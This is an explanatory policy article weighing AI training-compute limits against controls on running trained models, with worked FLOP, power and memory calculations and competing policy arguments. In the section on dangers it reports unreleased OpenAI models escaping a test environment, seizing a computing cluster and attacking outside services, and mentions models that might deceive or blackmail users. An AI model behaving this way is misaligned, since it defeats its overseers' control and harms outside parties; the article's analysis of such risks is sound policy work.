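# Limiting AI training runs or controlling who may run trained models: how the two compare

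## Making a model and running it: the two places a rule can apply

Developers make a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through *training*, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips. Each request to the finished model then sets off a far smaller computation, called *inference* or running the model. A government that wants to restrain dangerous AI can limit large training runs, so that certain models are never made, or control who may run the finished ones. Training and inference need different amounts of hardware, located in different places and controlled by different people, and much of the disagreement about which to regulate follows from these differences.

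### Training, weights and inference

Today's models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between two units has a strength, recorded as a number called a *weight*. A new network has random weights and produces nonsense. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough adjustments, the weights encode what the model can do, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. The weights are stored as ordinary computer files. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

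Training begins with *pre-training*. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, usually training it to predict a missing piece, such as the next word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet much use as an assistant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that pre-training often uses more computation than any other stage of development. Early proposals to limit training were aimed mainly at this stage.

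In *post-training*, the developer adapts the base model to its purpose. One method, supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In another, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, the developer scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people who rate the answers, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical result is right or a piece of code works. Each attempt is inference, so the chips spend part of a reinforcement-learning run running the model, but the whole run counts as training because it changes the weights.

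Post-training usually needs less computation than pre-training, and it does not have to happen at the original developer's site. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them.

The weights don't change during inference. When a person asks for a travel plan, the model writes one using what it learned in training about geography, transport and food. The amount of computation per answer can vary widely. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model rejected "pencil" and "candle" before answering "coffee bean". *Inference scaling* means using more computation at the time of use to get better results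 from the same weights.

### Three units of measurement

A *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP. In 2023 the United States set a reporting threshold for training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

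Engineers have a rule of thumb that shows how training and running compare. For each fragment of text (a *token*, roughly three quarters of a word), running a model takes about two FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the algorithm must also work out how to change each weight. Take a model with 100 billion weights and a training set of 10 trillion tokens:

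- Training: 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP.

The training run used as much computation as 30 billion such answers. A single user therefore needs only a tiny fraction of the developer's hardware, while a service that gives a billion answers a day uses as much computation in a month as the training run did. This matters for regulation because running a model for the whole world is a large and visible industrial activity, while running it for oneself is not.

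A *cluster* is a group of chips that work together as a single system, usually in one data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chips and their servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A cluster is measured by its speed, in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOPS for this speed and FLOP for the total number of operations in a training run. A cluster that performs 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations after a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A real run would take longer, because clusters fall well short of their theoretical peak speed.

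Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert counts of them into *H100-equivalents*. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100. By this method, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The unit compares only arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which is a weakness for anyone drafting a rule. Training depends heavily on those links and inference much less, so two sites with the same number of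 H100-equivalents may differ greatly in their ability to train.

### Why regulators turned to hardware

The idea of using computing hardware as a policy tool goes back at least to Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It drew wider attention once researchers had shown that a model's performance improves predictably with the amount of computation used to train it. A regulator who could see where the largest amounts of computation went would therefore have a fair idea of where the most capable models would appear. Sastry and colleagues cite figures showing that the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

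In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how one party could check that another was obeying a rule on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) He drew on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, depending on how long they run and how they are configured, and inspectors have spent decades telling the two uses apart. AI chips pose a similar problem because harmful and harmless training runs may use identical hardware. Shavit assumed an opponent who would cheat only if it could do so undetected, and proposed a scheme with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors could check the snapshots against these records. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody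 could build up a secret stock.

Shavit stated that his scheme does not cover running a forbidden model once it exists. People can copy the model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. To stop them through hardware, a state would have to monitor what citizens do on their own computers, which he considered ethically unacceptable. This objection is part of his case for regulating training instead.

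A year later, Sastry and eighteen colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes set out what became the standard version of the idea. They identified four properties that make compute (computing power and the hardware that supplies it) easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

Compute is *detectable* because a large cluster occupies an industrial building and needs a lot of power and cooling. It is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Algorithms are harder to restrict, and the US government failed when it tried in the 1970s to limit access to the RSA encryption method. Compute is also *quantifiable*, because officials can count chips and look up their specifications. Its *supply chain is concentrated*. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that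 only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

The same paper also rates the finished model on these properties, and the comparison is directly relevant to choosing between limits on training runs and controls on who may run trained models.

| Property | What it means | Computing hardware | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | An outsider can find it | High | Low |
| Excludability | Its holder can deny it to others | High | Medium |
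| Quantifiability | An outsider can measure it | High | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | Few organisations produce it | High | High |

Trained models get their one high rating because few organisations can build them. That small number does not help a regulator once copies are circulating.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* has since repeated the four properties. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these properties have limits. An operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. A satellite picture of a known data centre does not show which programs are running there. The amount of computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

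Governments began to act on the idea before the theory was complete. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. A year later President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act also sets a training compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute governance as practised so far as "a governance of training".

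### The two kinds of rule

A *training limit* bans training runs above a set size, or requires a licence or declaration for them. It applies to the organisation that trains the model and, in many proposals, to the owner of the data centre, which is often a different company. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing power. The limit's main attraction is that it takes effect before the model exists. This also causes its main difficulty, because the regulator cannot test the model and has to judge it by the size of the computation. Some proposals, including a draft international agreement that Barnett builds on, would prohibit all runs above a threshold but let people keep using existing models.

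An *access control* governs who may run a model, for which purposes and under what checks. A government might require providers to verify their customers' identity, restrict certain capabilities to vetted laboratories, or forbid particular uses. Such a rule can distinguish between a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner who want to use the same model, which a training limit cannot do. But the model still exists, so anyone who gets past the control can use its capabilities. A rule about customers also doesn't restrict how the developer uses the model internally.

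How well an access control works depends on where the weights are. A *hosted service* keeps them on the provider's machines, and users send requests through an account. The provider can refuse a customer, filter requests and answers, keep records and close the account. Many of these safeguards are part of the surrounding software, not the model. ChatGPT, for example, wraps several models in an interface with content processing and web access. Someone who is *self-hosting* runs a copy of the weights on hardware that they own or rent, and nobody has to approve their requests. The provider's filters do not come with the weights. A cloud company may know who rents its hardware, but there is no such check on someone who uses their own machine.

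A developer can lose control over who runs a model in a moment, by publishing the weights or through theft. Regaining that control is much harder. Ordinary training already leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and Barnett describes proving to another state that every copy is gone as an unsolved problem. Sastry and colleagues expect any serious regime to include rules on use, but they argue that such rules alone cannot prevent the gravest harms, because small deployments are so hard to find.

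That argument dates from a time when capability came mostly from larger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that the line between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". The two can still be told apart, since training changes the weights and inference does not. But a small training run is now a weaker sign that a model is harmless, so a training limit alone offers less assurance. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds remain useful for initial screening but must be combined with rules on inference. Those rules would have to work for both hosted services and private copies, and it was the problem of private copies that led Shavit to focus on training.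 A government choosing between the two kinds of rule, or combining them, therefore has to ask which it can enforce, against whom, at what cost and for how long.

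## Deciding which danger the rule should prevent

Training limits and access controls prevent different harms, so a government has to decide which harm it most wants to prevent before it can choose between them.

| Danger | Would a training limit reach it? | Would an access control reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| A future model nobody can control | Yes, if making the model takes a run above the limit | Only if it binds the developer's own use |
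| AI that automates AI research | Yes, until such a model exists | Only if it binds the developer's own use |
| Criminal misuse of an existing model | No | Partly on hosted services, hardly at all for private copies |
| Fraud, unfair decisions and other everyday harms | No | Only through rules about purposes |

### What each rule can reach

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes loss of control as AI systems pursuing unintended goals and disempowering humanity, possibly to the point of extinction. A training limit acts on this danger directly, as long as the dangerous model needs a larger run than the limit allows. Rules about who may run a trained model come too late, and they make little sense if the model might blackmail its own users. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025),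 a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that a tendency to deceive would probably arise during training, and that users could do little to detect or correct it.

Harm may also occur before a model has any customers. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted in an August 2026 report that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Identity checks on customers could not have prevented the attack, but a rule about how a developer runs its own models might have. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would let the government suspend either the development or the deployment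 of a model if catastrophe were imminent, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research, which creates a different danger. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's definition of the danger, which is that people might misuse models that speed up AI progress and that this could lead to the unsafe creation or spread of other powerful models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* explains that the change could be abrupt because, soon after a model can do an AI researcher's job, its developer could run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers today. Those copies could improve training methods and network designs without waiting for new chip factories. The Institute for Progress expects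 harm because dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences, and because humans would oversee less of the work.

Evidence is mixed on how near this is. In a project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days improved it by 23%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used a simple forecasting model to estimate that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But the Institute for Progress cites independent benchmarking by Epoch AI that, as of August 2026, showed no recent speed-up in general capabilities.

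A training limit can prevent the creation of an automated researcher if making one takes a run above the limit. Once the model exists, it does its research through inference and small experimental runs on the developer's own chips, which neither a training limit nor a rule about customers covers. The model may also find methods that let its successors stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law should cover such a successor on the grounds that a covered model designed its architecture, and they see many possible answers. A government worried about automated research therefore needs a rule about what developers do in-house as well as any limit on training. An international group of scientists has proposed one such rule, that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval.

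If the danger is criminal misuse, a training limit can keep a more capable model from criminals, but it cannot take away the models they already have. The provider of a hosted service can do more, but how much depends on whether the request itself looks dangerous. A question about a hazardous virus may stand out, but phishing is harder to catch. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, breaks phishing into steps: scanning social media, choosing a target, writing a personal message and using the stolen password. The attacker's own software connects these steps. If the model is asked only to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

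Neither rule does much to stop a criminal who has a private copy of a model, unless it is enforced on small private clusters. The remaining defences are outside the AI system, such as email filters, software patches and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Everyday harms don't require a frontier model. Insurers and banks can make unfair decisions about claims and loans with small, specialised systems that fall far below any plausible training limit. Controlling who may run the model would also do little, because the bank is a legitimate user and the harm depends on what it does with the output. The law already covers some everyday harms, such as identity fraud, which is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses.

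Rules about uses can cover more, but they are hard to draft. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

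### The case for never training the model

Barnett makes the fullest case for acting on training. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm itself or substantially help to develop a model that could. The term also covers any model that someone could modify to do either. His argument then runs as follows:

1. Once a developer has trained such a model, no government can prove to another that every copy is gone.
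2. The model therefore remains a threat, and containing it means controlling inference.
3. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of only a few, so governments would have to find and monitor even small clusters.
4. This would be far more costly than preventing the training.
5. Governments should therefore stop anyone from training the model. While no such model exists, people can go on running the existing ones freely.

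The point about deletion is strongest between rival states. Barnett notes that even tamper-proof records of a training run would not prove that every copy of the weights had been deleted, because someone could read the weights from physical signals that leak from the hardware, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Within one country, a lower standard of proof may be acceptable. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action may be enough for domestic enforcement, and Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that would settle for considerably lower assurance.

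How much small clusters matter depends on the danger. One copy of a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon may be enough for a disaster. Forethought's scenario of automated research involves a very large number of copies working at once, which takes a lot of hardware. Barnett concedes that if dangerous results take a lot of inference computation, perhaps only large clusters could produce them, which governments would already be monitoring under his plan.

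Barnett gives no figures for his cost comparison. Watching a few large sites is plausibly cheaper than watching many small ones, but his plan involves much more than watching sites. Governments would move all AI clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips and inspect one another's sites. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some such restrictions. A full comparison would also count the benefits lost when models are not trained, which he treats mainly as a political obstacle.

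Barnett's case for leaving people free to run existing models is the part of his argument that new developments could most easily undermine, because it assumes that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous. His definition of such danger is broad, and the Institute for Progress reports that current models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. This doesn't prove that any model meets the definition, and Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. If an existing model met the definition, his own plan would no longer allow unrestricted inference. Governments would have to look for forbidden uses or check that chips run only approved models. Barnett and colleagues had also concluded in 2025 that once dangerous systems exist, governance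 has to turn to inference, and rules on training become less relevant.

### The case for regulating use

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters of regulating uses want developers to be free to experiment without licences or detailed technical standards. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would put the main defences at the targets of attacks, and these defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

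They apply the same reasoning to loss of control. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent, with disastrous results. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is above zero. They argue that a system will have to perform well in less critical work before an organisation trusts it with important decisions. They give the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and steals them from the shop, which would lead its makers to switch it off and redesign it. They treat deception by models as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

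The July 2026 break-out is a problem for this argument because the models attacked outside companies before anyone had released them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote before the incident, could reply that it was the kind of early failure that leads to a redesign. The incident shows that serious harm can begin before deployment, but not that such harm would grow into a catastrophe.

They argue against limiting development mainly because of its drawbacks. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that restricts how many actors can obtain powerful AI. This includes licences to build or distribute models and bans on open weights, so their objection covers many access controls as well as training limits. They argue that such policies reduce competition and leave many applications dependent on the same few models. A flaw in one model would then affect every application built on it, much as worms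 spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders could also lose useful tools. Google, for example, uses language models to help find security flaws in open-source software.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A training limit does the first two even when a legislature passes it. They also argue that nuclear controls were enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions would gain a few months at most.

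A defender of training limits can answer that the most capable models do depend on advanced chips, a scarce physical input. The gap of a few months also exists while the followers are free to keep training. A limit that applied to them too would hold back open-weight models along with closed ones. This answer only works if the limit is international, as Barnett insists it must be.

Both sides expect falling training costs to weaken a limit over time, but they draw opposite conclusions. Barnett wants governments to act early and to restrict research as well. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that enforcement would have to become more and more demanding, and that a society that had relied on restrictions would suffer more when they failed. They would rather work on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. This would include looking for security flaws in hospitals and power grids,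 and tracking access to dangerous biological materials. They concede that governments have done little of this so far, and that it requires many agencies to work well together. Their opponents can fairly reply that these defences cannot replace a limit until they are built.

Each side also claims to prevent a concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to put AI in the hands of a few companies. Barnett and colleagues list extreme concentration of power among the risks of advanced AI that a halt would address. A licence that only a few companies can obtain protects them from competition, while a ban on all runs above a certain size denies the more powerful model to everyone. Even a ban gives new powers to the officials who enforce it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), accepts that steering AI requires giving some group the means to do so, and treats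 this as a reason to design the mechanism carefully.

The policy advice does not depend entirely on the view that AI is a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that view but says Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions may be right, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

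### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think both kinds of rule are badly targeted. Rules about uses burden a huge number of people and miss dangers that arise in training, while rules about models depend on training compute, which no longer tracks capability closely. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model of 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a Californian bill of that year. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them.

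They propose regulating the developer as a whole. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI, though the figure is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. They model the proposal on financial regulation, where products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines, by contrast, seldom become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one by one.

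This approach suits the two dangers that can arise inside a developer, loss of control and automated research. A regulator could ask how the company runs unreleased models, whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems, and how it protects research secrets that a foreign state could use to build its own models. The regulator could also consider many small models working together, even though each might be below a compute threshold.

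Some papers still defend thresholds based on training compute. Besides the usual arguments, *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that a compute threshold would automatically exempt small developers, because the largest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators could make rough forecasts from compute while capability came mainly from larger training runs. Regulators could not make such forecasts from a spending threshold.

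The greater weakness of the company-based proposal is that it specifies which companies to regulate but not what to require of them. A government could limit their training runs, regulate their in-house research or merely require them to publish a safety plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The US executive branch is considering a version of the idea that would create an industry body with binding rules. According to Lawfare, the body would enforce these rules on all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules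 would stifle development. Whether the government or an industry body sets the rules, company-based regulation does nothing about a criminal who is already running an open-weight model.

### Restraint on condition

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded with a conditional proposal. Governments and companies would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move chips and staff into running existing models for more people and building new applications, or into making further automation safer.

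This restricts what a developer does with its own models while encouraging everyone else to use them. Other supporters of pacing mean something closer to a training limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level appears in a country or internationally.

For now the Institute for Progress recommends only preparations, such as transparency requirements and research into verification. It sets five criteria for any measure:

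- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the risks of automated research turn out to be unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

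An immediate ban on large training runs would do well on the second criterion, since people could keep using existing models. It would do badly on the third, because the world would lose the benefits of new models even if the danger proved imaginary. Strict controls on customers would do the reverse, since they leave development alone but slow the spread of existing models. Some of the measures Barnett recommends for the present, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, fit the criteria much better, and the institute recommends similar measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer policies that remain useful if their assumptions turn out to be wrong, so there is less disagreement about what to do this year than about the danger.

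The institute's own staff have doubts about going further. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. Barnett would object that a conditional rule works only if someone can recognise the threshold before a developer crosses it, and he argues that the field cannot yet do this. If nobody can verifiably delete the model that crosses the threshold, a government that waited for proof would have lost the easier option of preventing the model from being trained.

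## Counting whom each rule would reach

A government enforcing a training limit has to find everyone who could carry out a forbidden run, while one enforcing an access control has to find everyone who could run the finished model. The size of each group depends mostly on how much hardware the job takes, which a few multiplications can show.

### How long a training run takes

The duration of a training run follows from one formula:

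time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the number of operations per second listed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

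The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a run of that size would take five months:

- Speed achieved: 10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second.
- Time: 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 145 days.

Someone with 16 H100s, which fill two standard servers, could not finish it in a lifetime. Even at 50% utilisation, to allow for the shorter distances in a small cluster, the result is:

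- Speed achieved: 16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.
- Time: 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (8 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 6.25 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or about 1,980 years.

The same 16 chips would need about 83 years to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but only about four years for a smaller run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

These times roughly halve if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the H100 a peak of 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in that format and says that most frontier runs probably use it. At the same utilisation, the three worked cases then take about 73 days, 1,000 years and two years. A rule that counts operations regardless of their precision treats both formats alike.

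The formula also leaves out memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. A model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes before it processed any text, which is the combined memory of 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The owner of 16 H100s would have to keep most of this data in slower memory, so training would take longer than the calculated 1,980 years.

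Developers rarely publish the numbers needed for the formula. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, gave Nautilus an outsider's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip were only as fast as an H100 working with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the run would have used roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, twice the figure for Grok 4. OpenAI's newer chips are faster, so the true total may be higher.

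### Chips, megawatts and money

A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data centre industry. That is 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for the other computing equipment in the building, and another 20% to 40% for cooling and electrical losses. It estimates that a new AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and power supply.

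For the 100,000 H100s in the first example, the conversion is:

- Computing equipment: 100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 = 145 megawatts.
- Whole site: 145 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 = 174 to 203 megawatts.
- Construction and hardware: 0.145 GW × $38 billion = $5.5 billion.

The equipment for the 16 H100s draws about 23 kilowatts, as much as some 20 American homes, and the servers and networking cost about $600,000. That cost is based on very large projects, so a small buyer might pay a rather different price. A company with 100,000 chips has spent thousands of times as much as one with 16, and has left records of permits, loans and power contracts that the smaller buyer has not.

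A regulator can also use the formula to work out how many chips would finish a run of a given size within a year. The next table does this for H100s at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. The last column gives Pilz and Heim's estimates of how many data centres of roughly that size or larger existed in 2023.

| Training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Power for computing equipment | Cost of the site | Data centres at about that size or above, 2023 |
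|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 80 | 0.12 MW | $4.4 million | 10,000–30,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 800 | 1.2 MW | $44 million | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 8,000 | 12 MW | $440 million | 335–1,325 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 80,000 | 120 MW | $4.4 billion | 110–225 |

The broad range in the 10<sup>25</sup> row comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements. Pilz and Heim did not count sites above one megawatt separately, so the number of such sites must lie between their figures for larger and smaller sites.

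The choice of threshold therefore changes the number of sites to check by a factor of around a hundred. The four proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare start at thresholds ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Inspectors would have to check even more sites if a violator were willing to train for two years, because that run would need only half as many chips as a one-year run.

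The last column counts data centres with enough power for the run in their row. An inspector would have to start with these buildings if there were no record of who had bought the chips. Most of them could not carry out the run today, because they host websites, banking systems and company records on ordinary processors. Pilz and Heim stress that only a small fraction contain large AI clusters.

### What it takes to run a model

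Running a model is mainly a question of memory. The chips have to hold all the weights, plus some working memory:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory

Developers usually release weights at 16 or 8 bits each (two bytes or one). Users can compress them to four bits (half a byte), usually with some loss of quality. The working memory holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so the model does not have to recompute them for each new word. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, this memory takes about half a megabyte per token at 16 bits. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore needs about 50 gigabytes. A single user needs that much only once, but a machine that serves many people needs it for each long conversation.

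Barnett gives the size of the top open models' weights as a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them would hold the weights. H100s normally come in servers of eight, so the user would need two servers, whose 1,280 gigabytes would leave 280 gigabytes of working memory. Nvidia's later B200 has about 180 gigabytes per chip, so a single server of eight is enough.

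The draft international agreement behind Barnett's plan would let anyone operate up to 16 H100 chips, or two servers, without monitoring. That is just enough to run a leading open model but far too few to train a frontier one, since 16 chips would need 1,980 years to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. Barnett accepts this consequence and thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

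Such a machine can be rented instead of bought for $600,000. To recover that price over four years of continuous rental, a cloud company would have to charge about $17 an hour, before electricity, staff and profit. Even at three times that rate, a week would cost less than $9,000. A fraud ring or a small company could afford this, though the cloud company would know who its customer was.

OpenAI's fleet gives a rough idea of how many people the two servers could serve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of its computing went to serving around one billion users, and the rest to research and training:

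- Users per H100-equivalent: 1 billion ÷ 870,000 = about 1,150.
- Users per 16 H100s: 1,150 × 16 = about 18,000.

This is an average over people who mostly ask a few short questions, and OpenAI can direct many of them to models much smaller than a terabyte. A big service also keeps its chips busy around the clock by combining requests from all over the world. Two servers running a top open model for programmers or automated agents would support far fewer people. But capacity for even a few hundred users would be enough for most companies and probably any criminal group.

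### Graphics cards, laptops and ordinary servers

The same memory formula shows what smaller machines can hold. The figures below keep a fifth of the memory free for working results.

| Machine | Memory | Largest model at 8 bits per weight | Largest model at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | 13 billion weights | 26 billion weights |
| Top consumer graphics card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 26 billion | 51 billion |
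| High-end laptop with shared memory | 128 GB | 102 billion | 205 billion |
| One server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 512 billion | 1,024 billion |
| One server with eight B200s | 1,440 GB | 1,152 billion | 2,304 billion |

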